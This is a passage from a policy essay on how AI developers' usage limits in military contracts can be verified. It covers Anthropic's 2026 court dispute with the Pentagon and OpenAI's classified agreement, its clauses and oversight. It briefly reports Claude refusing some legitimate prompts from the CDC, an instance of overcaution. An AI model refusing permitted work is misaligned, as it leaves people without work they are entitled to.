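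Other companies already publish some comparable figures. For the second half of 2025, Cloudflare, which provides security and hosting for websites, reported receiving 121,681 copyright complaints about content it hosted and acting on 67,941 of them. It reported receiving 176 complaints about threats and acting on 7. Cloudflare explained that complaints are often incomplete or concern content that someone has already dealt with. Readers may still think that 7 is too few, but they can use the published figures to question it. OpenAI and Anthropic also report how many cases they refer to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, which shows that they can count some violations by type.

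Developers have fair reasons to withhold some of this information. A precise detection rate for each rule could help attackers choose which rules to try to break, and a small number of exceptions might identify a secret customer. Delaying the figures and using broad categories would avoid much of this risk. For red lines, though, developers should not copy the ranges used for national security orders, because a band of 0–99 doesn't show whether there were any exceptions, which is what an outsider needs to know. The developer could instead report "none" or "one or more" for each red line, without naming the customer. If a classified contract prevents even that, the developer can say that its statement excludes classified work, so that readers know not to rely on it there.

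## Anthropic's two limits on Pentagon use and the dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In response, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Developers rarely disclose such refusals or the negotiations behind them, but this dispute went to court, where the government had to file its internal records. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, relying mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

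### The contract and its special policy

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. That July, Anthropic won one of the Pentagon's AI contracts worth up to $200 million.

A special usage policy covered this work. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These two limits are much narrower than Anthropic's general policy. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, while the general policy forbids tracking anyone without consent.

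The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The negotiations and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the next three months trading draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

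Amodei supported the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be disastrous. For the limit on surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually remove the reliability objection to autonomous warfare, but they would probably make the legal problem with surveillance worse.

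On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. One heading read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum left Michael little room to compromise, because accepting Anthropic's limits would have meant departing from the secretary's written instructions.

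Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

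Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day, Michael told Amodei by email that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

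### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from sensitive systems. Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic had to bring two cases, both of which it filed on 9 March.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
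| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Can open insistence on contract terms make a vendor a risk? | No | Yes, if the terms let it control how the system works |

Section 3252 concerns adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. Lin held that this covers covert acts, not an open disagreement about a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did not order the Pentagon to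 keep using Claude and said it was free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision under the other law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, criticised the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The 2018 law covers suppliers that might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA, the majority decided that a company can manipulate a system without a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception.

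After Lin's ruling, Michael kept insisting that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was right about the designation under the 2018 law, which Lin had no power to review. The government had already appealed her March order, although both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

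Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the Pentagon's business. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow.

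### What Anthropic could see and stop

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. Its monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the tool can't block a request or change how the model behaves.

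Lin's order describes the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see directly how the military used Claude, and it could not read the prompts. Once it had supplied a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not alter the model or shut it down. An update would require a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to install it.

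These facts helped Anthropic win in California. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it had no means of doing this, and the government produced nothing to contradict it. But Anthropic's best answer to the charge of sabotage also meant that it could not police its own rule. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search Americans' messages in bulk, Anthropic would have had no way of noticing from the system itself.

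Model training is a partial exception, because a model can refuse a request that its developer never sees. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Trained refusals can therefore affect a government customer, though in this case they interfered with legitimate work. They would be a crude way to enforce a ban on mass surveillance, since a single request to summarise some messages rarely reveals how many other people's messages an agency is processing.

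### The four questions applied

On paper, the limits bound the Pentagon's use of Claude through a policy that the companies providing the platforms had accepted. Outsiders know this largely because of the lawsuit, and they usually can't learn as much about a government customer.

It is less clear whether Anthropic would have waived the limits. According to a declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer to permit exceptions. If Michael's account is right, the two limits were not absolute. If the negotiations had succeeded, outsiders would probably never have heard about the offer or any exceptions that followed.

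Anthropic depended on the Pentagon and its contractors to detect breaches of its limits. The court record shows Anthropic asking about a military use once, when an unnamed executive commented to a software vendor about Claude's role in an operation. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's memo still cited the episode as a reason to consider the company a threat. An AI developer that has to ask its business partners about possible breaches will be less inclined to do so if the customer treats questions as hostility.

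If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could presumably have complained, gone to court or withheld its next model, but it could not have switched off the model the Pentagon already had. Microsoft, by contrast, could disable Unit 8200's subscriptions because the archive was on its own servers.

### Did the cost make the limits credible?

Anthropic's refusal looks like a costly signal, and the argument that it made the limits credible has five steps:

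1. Anthropic knew before it refused that it could lose far more than one contract.
2. It could have avoided the loss by accepting the Pentagon's terms.
3. A company that did not care about the limits would have accepted them.
4. Anthropic therefore probably cares about the limits.
5. Because Anthropic cares, the limits will hold.

The first step is well supported, since Hegseth had stated the penalty two days earlier. Anthropic later estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses. In April, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit judges described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department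 of War*. Still, even a fraction of Anthropic's estimate would exceed the $200 million contract.

The government's arguments complicate the second step. Its lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. If so, refusing hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. But Hegseth had said the opposite in his ultimatum, and the refusal's value as a signal depends on what Anthropic believed when it refused.

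The third step is easier to attack, because a refusal can also attract customers, employees and admiration. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is certain it will lose a $200 million contract, sees a 20 percent chance of losing another $2 billion, and expects the publicity to bring in $500 million. Its expected cost is $200 million + $400 million − $500 million, or $100 million. If it thinks the courts will probably protect it and puts the chance of the larger loss at 10 percent, it expects to gain $100 million. A refusal could therefore be a sensible business decision even for a company that did not care about surveillance or weapons.

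There is little evidence of what Anthropic gained by refusing, and nobody has published an estimate of how much new business the refusal brought in. The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue and rising valuation, but Lin gave these little weight because they came after her March order had blocked the measures. Before that order, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

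On balance, the refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic cares about these two limits. A company concerned mainly with its image could have signed and published a statement of principles, at much less risk. But the refusal isn't evidence that Anthropic cares about its other restrictions, most of which it had agreed to drop for the Pentagon. That concession may make the two limits more believable, since Anthropic kept them after giving up so much else. It should also make outsiders less confident that Anthropic would keep a restriction in its general policy under pressure from an important customer.

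The last step fails because Anthropic's sincerity had almost no effect on whether the military complied. A developer's sincerity protects people only if it leads the developer to stop more forbidden uses. Anthropic could neither see nor block forbidden uses of Claude Gov, so even a completely sincere developer would have stopped almost none unless the model itself refused. The Pentagon may well have obeyed the limits anyway, because its lawyers take contracts seriously. But outsiders would then be trusting the Pentagon, and Anthropic's sacrifice is not evidence of the Pentagon's intentions.

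The refusal made it harder for Anthropic to abandon the limits openly, because everyone would notice the reversal. A secret exception in a classified contract would be less risky for Anthropic. The Pentagon is replacing Claude, so it will soon comply with the limits simply because it no longer uses the model, but its agencies could still conduct surveillance with another developer's model.

### The government's case

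The government's main argument is that it, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can replace a president and Congress can restrict the military, but neither can remove Anthropic's executives for making a bad decision about national defence. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, the armed forces would have to follow many sets of private rules, and a few executives could effectively forbid things that the law allows. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might strongly dislike another supplier's.

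A vendor's veto can also be dangerous. Suppose drones attack a base, and the only defence fast enough depends on Claude choosing targets without human approval. According to Michael, the commander would have had to phone Anthropic first. Obeying the contract might mean losing the base. The commander would be physically able to ignore it, but doing so would show everyone else that such limits don't count in an emergency.

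The Pentagon also has to trust a vendor whose product it cannot fully inspect. Huamani's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (2026) quoted government lawyers who told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would physical hardware. The legal publication Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but agreed that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability.

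These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. They are much weaker reasons for ordering civilian agencies such as the housing finance regulator to drop Claude. The government also undermined its claim to fear sabotage. Michael was still pursuing a contract the day after the designation, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas.

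The argument from democracy is stronger, though it assumes that elected officials can see what the military does with AI. Senator Warren complained in July that Congress had learned almost nothing about the Pentagon's classified AI agreements. The argument also assumes that Congress has decided which uses to allow, when it may not have considered them. Amodei's concern about surveillance was mostly about uses that Congress may not have considered. Without legislation, some people have a reason to want a private veto, even though it is a poor substitute.

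### What "any lawful use" leaves a vendor

Hegseth's memorandum applies to the whole Pentagon and to every AI vendor, so a developer that wants a limit stricter than the law can no longer expect to get it into a Pentagon contract. It can turn down the work, as Anthropic did, or ask for wording that restates existing legal limits, which is roughly what OpenAI did in the agreement discussed next. Such wording may still be useful if the law later weakens and the contract keeps the older standard.

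A developer could also accept the clause and rely on technical controls, but the customer may demand a say over those too. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. Henderson also warned that under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Outsiders have most reason to believe a restriction when the developer can enforce it, so the features that would reassure them could now help the Pentagon justify excluding the developer. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

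The proposed procurement clause for civilian agencies could spread the problem beyond the military, depending on its final wording. Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches of government, so it has substantial civilian business to lose. If the clause required "any lawful use", a federal immigration officer could use Claude to track someone as far as the law allowed, while Anthropic's general ban would still apply to the city detective in the earlier example.

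A developer would then have to give up federal sales, including sales through resellers, to keep its surveillance ban for every customer. If it kept selling to the government, the ban might still apply to other customers, but it would no longer be a red line. Federal agencies would face only the limits Congress and the courts had set, and Amodei objected that those limits had not caught up with AI.

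## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the attempt to check it from outside

On 27 February 2026, hours after the government moved to cut off Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the condition Anthropic had refused, that the Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but said it had secured Anthropic's two limits and added a third. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, sets out three red lines, which bar using the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

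### The four safeguards

OpenAI relies on four safeguards to protect these red lines. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs the safety stack and keeps "full discretion" over it. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the military. The contract also restricts what the Pentagon may do, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

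OpenAI said other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court record in Anthropic's case later gave this claim some support. If OpenAI runs live classifiers on the Pentagon's traffic, it can stop a forbidden request as it happens, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

The cloud rule probably restricts less. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That may be true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a model on a distant server could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the rule made no difference because a model used this way would run in the cloud anyway.

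OpenAI also seems to have given up a broader limit. When it announced its first Pentagon pilot in 2025, OpenAI required all uses to be consistent with its usage policies. The contract clauses it published in 2026 don't mention those policies.

### What the original clauses forbid

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract. The clauses are narrower than the red lines they are supposed to protect. In the surveillance clause, "US persons" roughly means citizens and permanent residents.

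| Red line | Published clause | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring under some limits may be acceptable |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing |
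| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" | Decisions that no existing rule reserves for humans |

All three clauses depend on other rules, some of which the government can change by itself. The "authorities" for surveillance are the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. A president can rewrite the executive order, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directives.

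OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if the government later loosens them. The published wording supports this only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the weapons clause cites by its date, 25 January 2023. The surveillance clause gives no such date. It mentions the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, but those are the years Congress first passed them, and it has amended both since.

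OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, said the company had intended "all lawful use" to refer to the law as it stood at signing. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects this reading because contract law doesn't usually work that way. An unpublished definition could still prove OpenAI right. But even then, the agreement would preserve both that law's protections and the gaps Anthropic had complained about.

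### Who interprets the terms

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) argues that the clauses leave interpretation to the Pentagon. Because OpenAI's limits refer to existing law and policy, the Pentagon is the first to decide whether a use is allowed, and often the only one. OpenAI could dispute the decision but might wait months or years for a ruling, and it could terminate the contract only after the forbidden use had taken place. Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, contrasts the clauses with the explicit prohibitions that Anthropic reportedly wanted and would have had the power to enforce.

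OpenAI's options in a dispute also depend on the type of contract. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor typically has to keep working while it argues its case and can usually win only money. An "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form that the Pentagon uses for prototypes, has no default dispute procedure, so the parties have only the remedies they negotiated. OpenAI did not say which type it had signed. HigherGov, a database of public contracts, lists OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award as an other transaction agreement, and records released in September 2026 suggest that the classified deal amended that award. If so, the unpublished clauses determine what OpenAI can do about a breach.

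Mulligan responded to this kind of criticism by arguing, according to The Decoder, that people can't distrust the government's interpretation of laws and contracts and still believe that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. She is partly right, since a government determined to break its word could ignore an explicit ban too. But an explicit ban makes a breach easier to recognise. If a contract forbids bulk analysis of Americans' data, the only dispute is over whether the analysis took place. Under OpenAI's original clauses, the Pentagon could admit to the analysis and argue that it was lawful.

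### The March amendment

Much of the early criticism concerned personal data that the government buys. Someone on X asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale, and she replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) noted that a declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes the Pentagon collecting such data. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

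By then OpenAI was losing users. Critics urged people to leave ChatGPT, and Claude overtook it as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store (Fortune, 2026). Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman concludes that this backlash, rather than any formal legal review, drove the amendment.

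On 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses:

- "Consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon must not let anyone "intentionally" use the system to conduct domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals.
- The Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of these people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

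OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI published no clause to that effect, and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he didn't believe the contract contained one. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Axios reported on 3 March that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

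The first clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which is ambiguous. It might mean that the ban fits with existing law, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published language favours the second reading, which would make the clause almost redundant.

The word "intentionally" causes a different problem, because intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners and call the collection incidental. In 2013 the Director of National Intelligence told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked soon showed that the agency routinely and knowingly collected such data. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or at least adding procedures for handling them. The clauses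 OpenAI published contain neither remedy.

### Purchased location data under both versions

Suppose an Army command believes foreign agents are watching three of its bases in the United States. It buys 90 days of location data on two million phones from a broker. Nearly all the phones belong to Americans. An analyst asks an OpenAI model which phones were near a base at night and had also been at a certain foreign consulate.

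The original text probably allows this. The Pentagon's lawyers have already treated such purchases as lawful, and the search for foreign agents is the "defined foreign intelligence purpose" the contract mentions. The remaining obstacle is the ban on unconstrained monitoring of private information. The Pentagon could reply that the search is limited to three bases and 90 days, and that data for sale to anyone isn't private.

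The amended text makes the Pentagon's case harder. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, Carson imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel might get around the new clauses. FISA defines surveillance narrowly, as intercepting communications, so the lawyer would argue that analysing purchased records isn't surveillance. The lawyer would also argue that tracking and monitoring imply watching someone over time, so a single search is neither. And the Pentagon only "understands" the limit to cover purchased data, which might be weaker than agreeing to a direct prohibition.

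The FISA argument looks the weakest of these. The second clause expressly covers the use of purchased data, and those words would have little effect if analysing such data could never count as surveillance. The argument about single searches is more worrying, because an analyst can learn a lot about thousands of people from one search. The Pentagon could also say that it was looking for foreign agents and that any Americans in the results were incidental.

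Suppose one of the phones belongs to an American accountant, and the analyst asks the model to map everywhere she went during the 90 days. The original text might still allow this if the search had a foreign intelligence purpose. The amended text should forbid it, because the analyst is deliberately tracking a particular American with purchased data. Despite his doubts, Carson thought the amendment would be a real improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, since current law lets intelligence agencies analyse such data. The amendment therefore seems to protect people an analyst singles out better than it protects everyone else in the file.

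### The search for the contract

Mulligan promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the relevant terms but had not provided one by 3 March, when she told a critic on X that she did not feel obliged to share contract language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could clear up the doubts.

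The Intercept then sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By September 2026 the government had released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept reported that the 27 February version of OpenAI's contract lets the company's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the military's combatant commands. This supports OpenAI's claim that it would have staff close to the work, though the clause describes their job as helping the government use the system.

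The February version also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain how OpenAI checks compliance with its red lines, but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this comparison shows little because the government has not released those companies' classified agreements.

Even finding the contracts can be hard, because other transaction agreements don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database. Poulson noted this in an article on a separate OpenAI agreement with US Cyber Command, which HigherGov lists at $3.5 million and dates to October 2025. OpenAI published the surveillance clauses from one agreement, but outsiders can't tell whether the Cyber Command agreement had similar ones.

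### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents, an expanded version of the 2025 contract numbered P00003, seemed to contradict OpenAI's account. Under P00003, OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models that "have minimal refusal rates", for national security work. A separate form, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003.

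The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that when its reporter asked about the clause, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date.

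OpenAI said it had "never agreed" to such language. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the clause in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract did not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is slightly narrower, since it would also be true if the parties had removed the phrase from an earlier version.

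There is decent evidence on both sides. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the pages it received was marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer initially confirmed the clause. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that does not change what the documents contain. But OpenAI's denial was specific, and releasing the executed contract could prove it false. A draft and a final version could easily share the number P00003, so the form signed on 6 February might refer to a different text. A clerical mistake seems somewhat more likely than a false denial by both parties, but only the executed contract can settle the question.

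The clause would not necessarily have broken a red line. Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, so a military customer has good reason to want fewer refusals, and classifiers outside the model could still block forbidden uses. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The clause would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models.

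Little has been settled since September. OpenAI and the Pentagon agree that the clause is not in force, but no corrected document appears to have become public by early December 2026. The February version has a section with the same "Mission Models" heading, but the government redacted all the text under it, so outsiders can't check what replaced the disputed definition. That version also predates the March amendment, whose wording outsiders know only from OpenAI and Altman.

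### What "independently verify" means

OpenAI wrote that its deployment would enable it "to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. "Independently" here means without relying on the Pentagon. Outsiders need verification by someone other than OpenAI, using evidence that OpenAI doesn't control.

The ability to check would still be valuable if OpenAI has it. A classifier could block a request before any harm occurred, whereas a contract dispute comes afterwards. But Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. None of the clauses OpenAI published gives it the "full discretion" it claims. Hegseth's January memorandum told the Pentagon to use models free from policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications, and a classifier could easily count as such a constraint.

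Altman has sounded less certain than OpenAI did in its post. He told employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. OpenAI may therefore be technically able to block a request but hesitate to do so.

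The location data would also be hard for classifiers to assess. They might detect American coordinates, but not whether the command bought the data, whose phones it covers or why the analyst wants the answer. As an invented example, suppose military users send a million prompts a day, 100 of which involve forbidden surveillance. A classifier that catches 80 percent of the forbidden prompts and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest will produce 80 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI's cleared staff would then have to ask the Pentagon about many of the flagged prompts, so the check would depend partly on the customer's answers.

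Everyone else has no way to check the claim. OpenAI's posts on the agreement don't promise outsiders access to the logs, the classifier settings or the results, and staff with clearances can't freely report what they see on a classified network. EFF argued that secret agreements and technical assurances had never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies. That may be too pessimistic about classifiers that can block a request, but outsiders have no evidence that OpenAI's classifiers have ever blocked one.

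### The July principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announces the company's July principles for national security work and applies them to all current and future partnerships, including the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI had held listening sessions with employees and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give independent judgment. He advised on the rules, which is different from checking whether the Pentagon follows them.

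OpenAI's surveillance principles also protect foreign visitors, whom the contract's phrase "US persons" generally excludes. Its weapons principles are looser than the red line announced in February. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision for every action. A system might therefore select and attack targets by itself if people had made an informed decision to deploy it and limited the types of target, the area and the duration.

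OpenAI considers its contractual restrictions consistent with the principles, and a contract can be stricter than a general policy. But outsiders now have three versions of the weapons rule: a flat ban in the announcements, a ban that applies only where existing rules require human control, and a standard of appropriate judgment. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported the flat ban. In a dispute, the Pentagon would presumably rely on the contract.

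OpenAI also says in its principles that it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". Government officials with the necessary authority, expertise and access should be able to oversee high-risk deployments, with help from audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk justifies them. The standard is sensible, but OpenAI has not published any assessment of whether its Pentagon deployment meets it.

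### What public overseers could examine

OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) announced an initiative to help the public bodies that oversee national security agencies. Over the following year, OpenAI plans to provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also test tools that let reviewers reconstruct how AI contributed to a government decision from the inputs, the outputs and any other software the model used. The oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials will see.

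Such tools could be useful, because a small team can't read millions of prompts by hand. But OpenAI has an obvious conflict of interest if overseers learn to examine its customers with its software and money. The company reduces the risk somewhat by leaving the findings to the overseers and promising to make the tools work with other developers' models where feasible. It also states that it neither has nor should have a role in overseeing the government. This is hard to reconcile with its promise to verify the red lines itself, unless it doesn't count blocking a forbidden use as oversight.

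Several kinds of overseer could check different parts of OpenAI's claim, if they had the necessary clearances and access:

| Who | What they could examine | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Prompts, outputs, data purchases and the legal advice behind them | Whether anyone used the models for forbidden surveillance |
| Congressional committees | The full contract, its amendments and the Pentagon's interpretation of "surveillance" | Whether the terms match OpenAI's public description |
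| Cleared outside auditors | Classifier settings, changes to the safety stack, and how staff handled flagged requests | Whether OpenAI's controls work and who can weaken them |

The inspector general could test the location data example most directly, by comparing what the Army command bought with what the analyst asked. OpenAI and an outside auditor might not see the purchase records. But the inspector general works inside the Pentagon and may depend on its staff to report problems. A former Pentagon AI official told The Intercept that the defence secretary might move aside a general who raised an alarm.

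Congress is better placed to settle the argument over the contract, although Senator Warren's July request for the terms suggests that members don't automatically receive them. An auditor would need access from both OpenAI and the Pentagon, and either could refuse unless a law or the contract required it to cooperate.

These overseers could help the public without publishing military secrets by answering four questions: whether the signed contract contains the March clauses, whether any other clause overrides them, whether OpenAI has controlled the safety stack throughout, and whether anyone has confirmed a breach. The first two answers would settle much of the dispute over the text without revealing anything about a military operation.

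OpenAI also supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. In November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate. A law against bulk analysis of commercially purchased location data on Americans would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it used, and inspectors could check compliance without first working out what OpenAI and the Pentagon meant by "intentionally".

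## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the proposal to audit AI companies

OpenAI's promise to check its own red lines would be more credible to outsiders if someone else checked them too. In an independent audit, a body that the company doesn't control examines non-public records and systems against a stated standard. But in most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. An experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement harms auditing and how much of that harm a reform can undo.

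### How plants bought their audits

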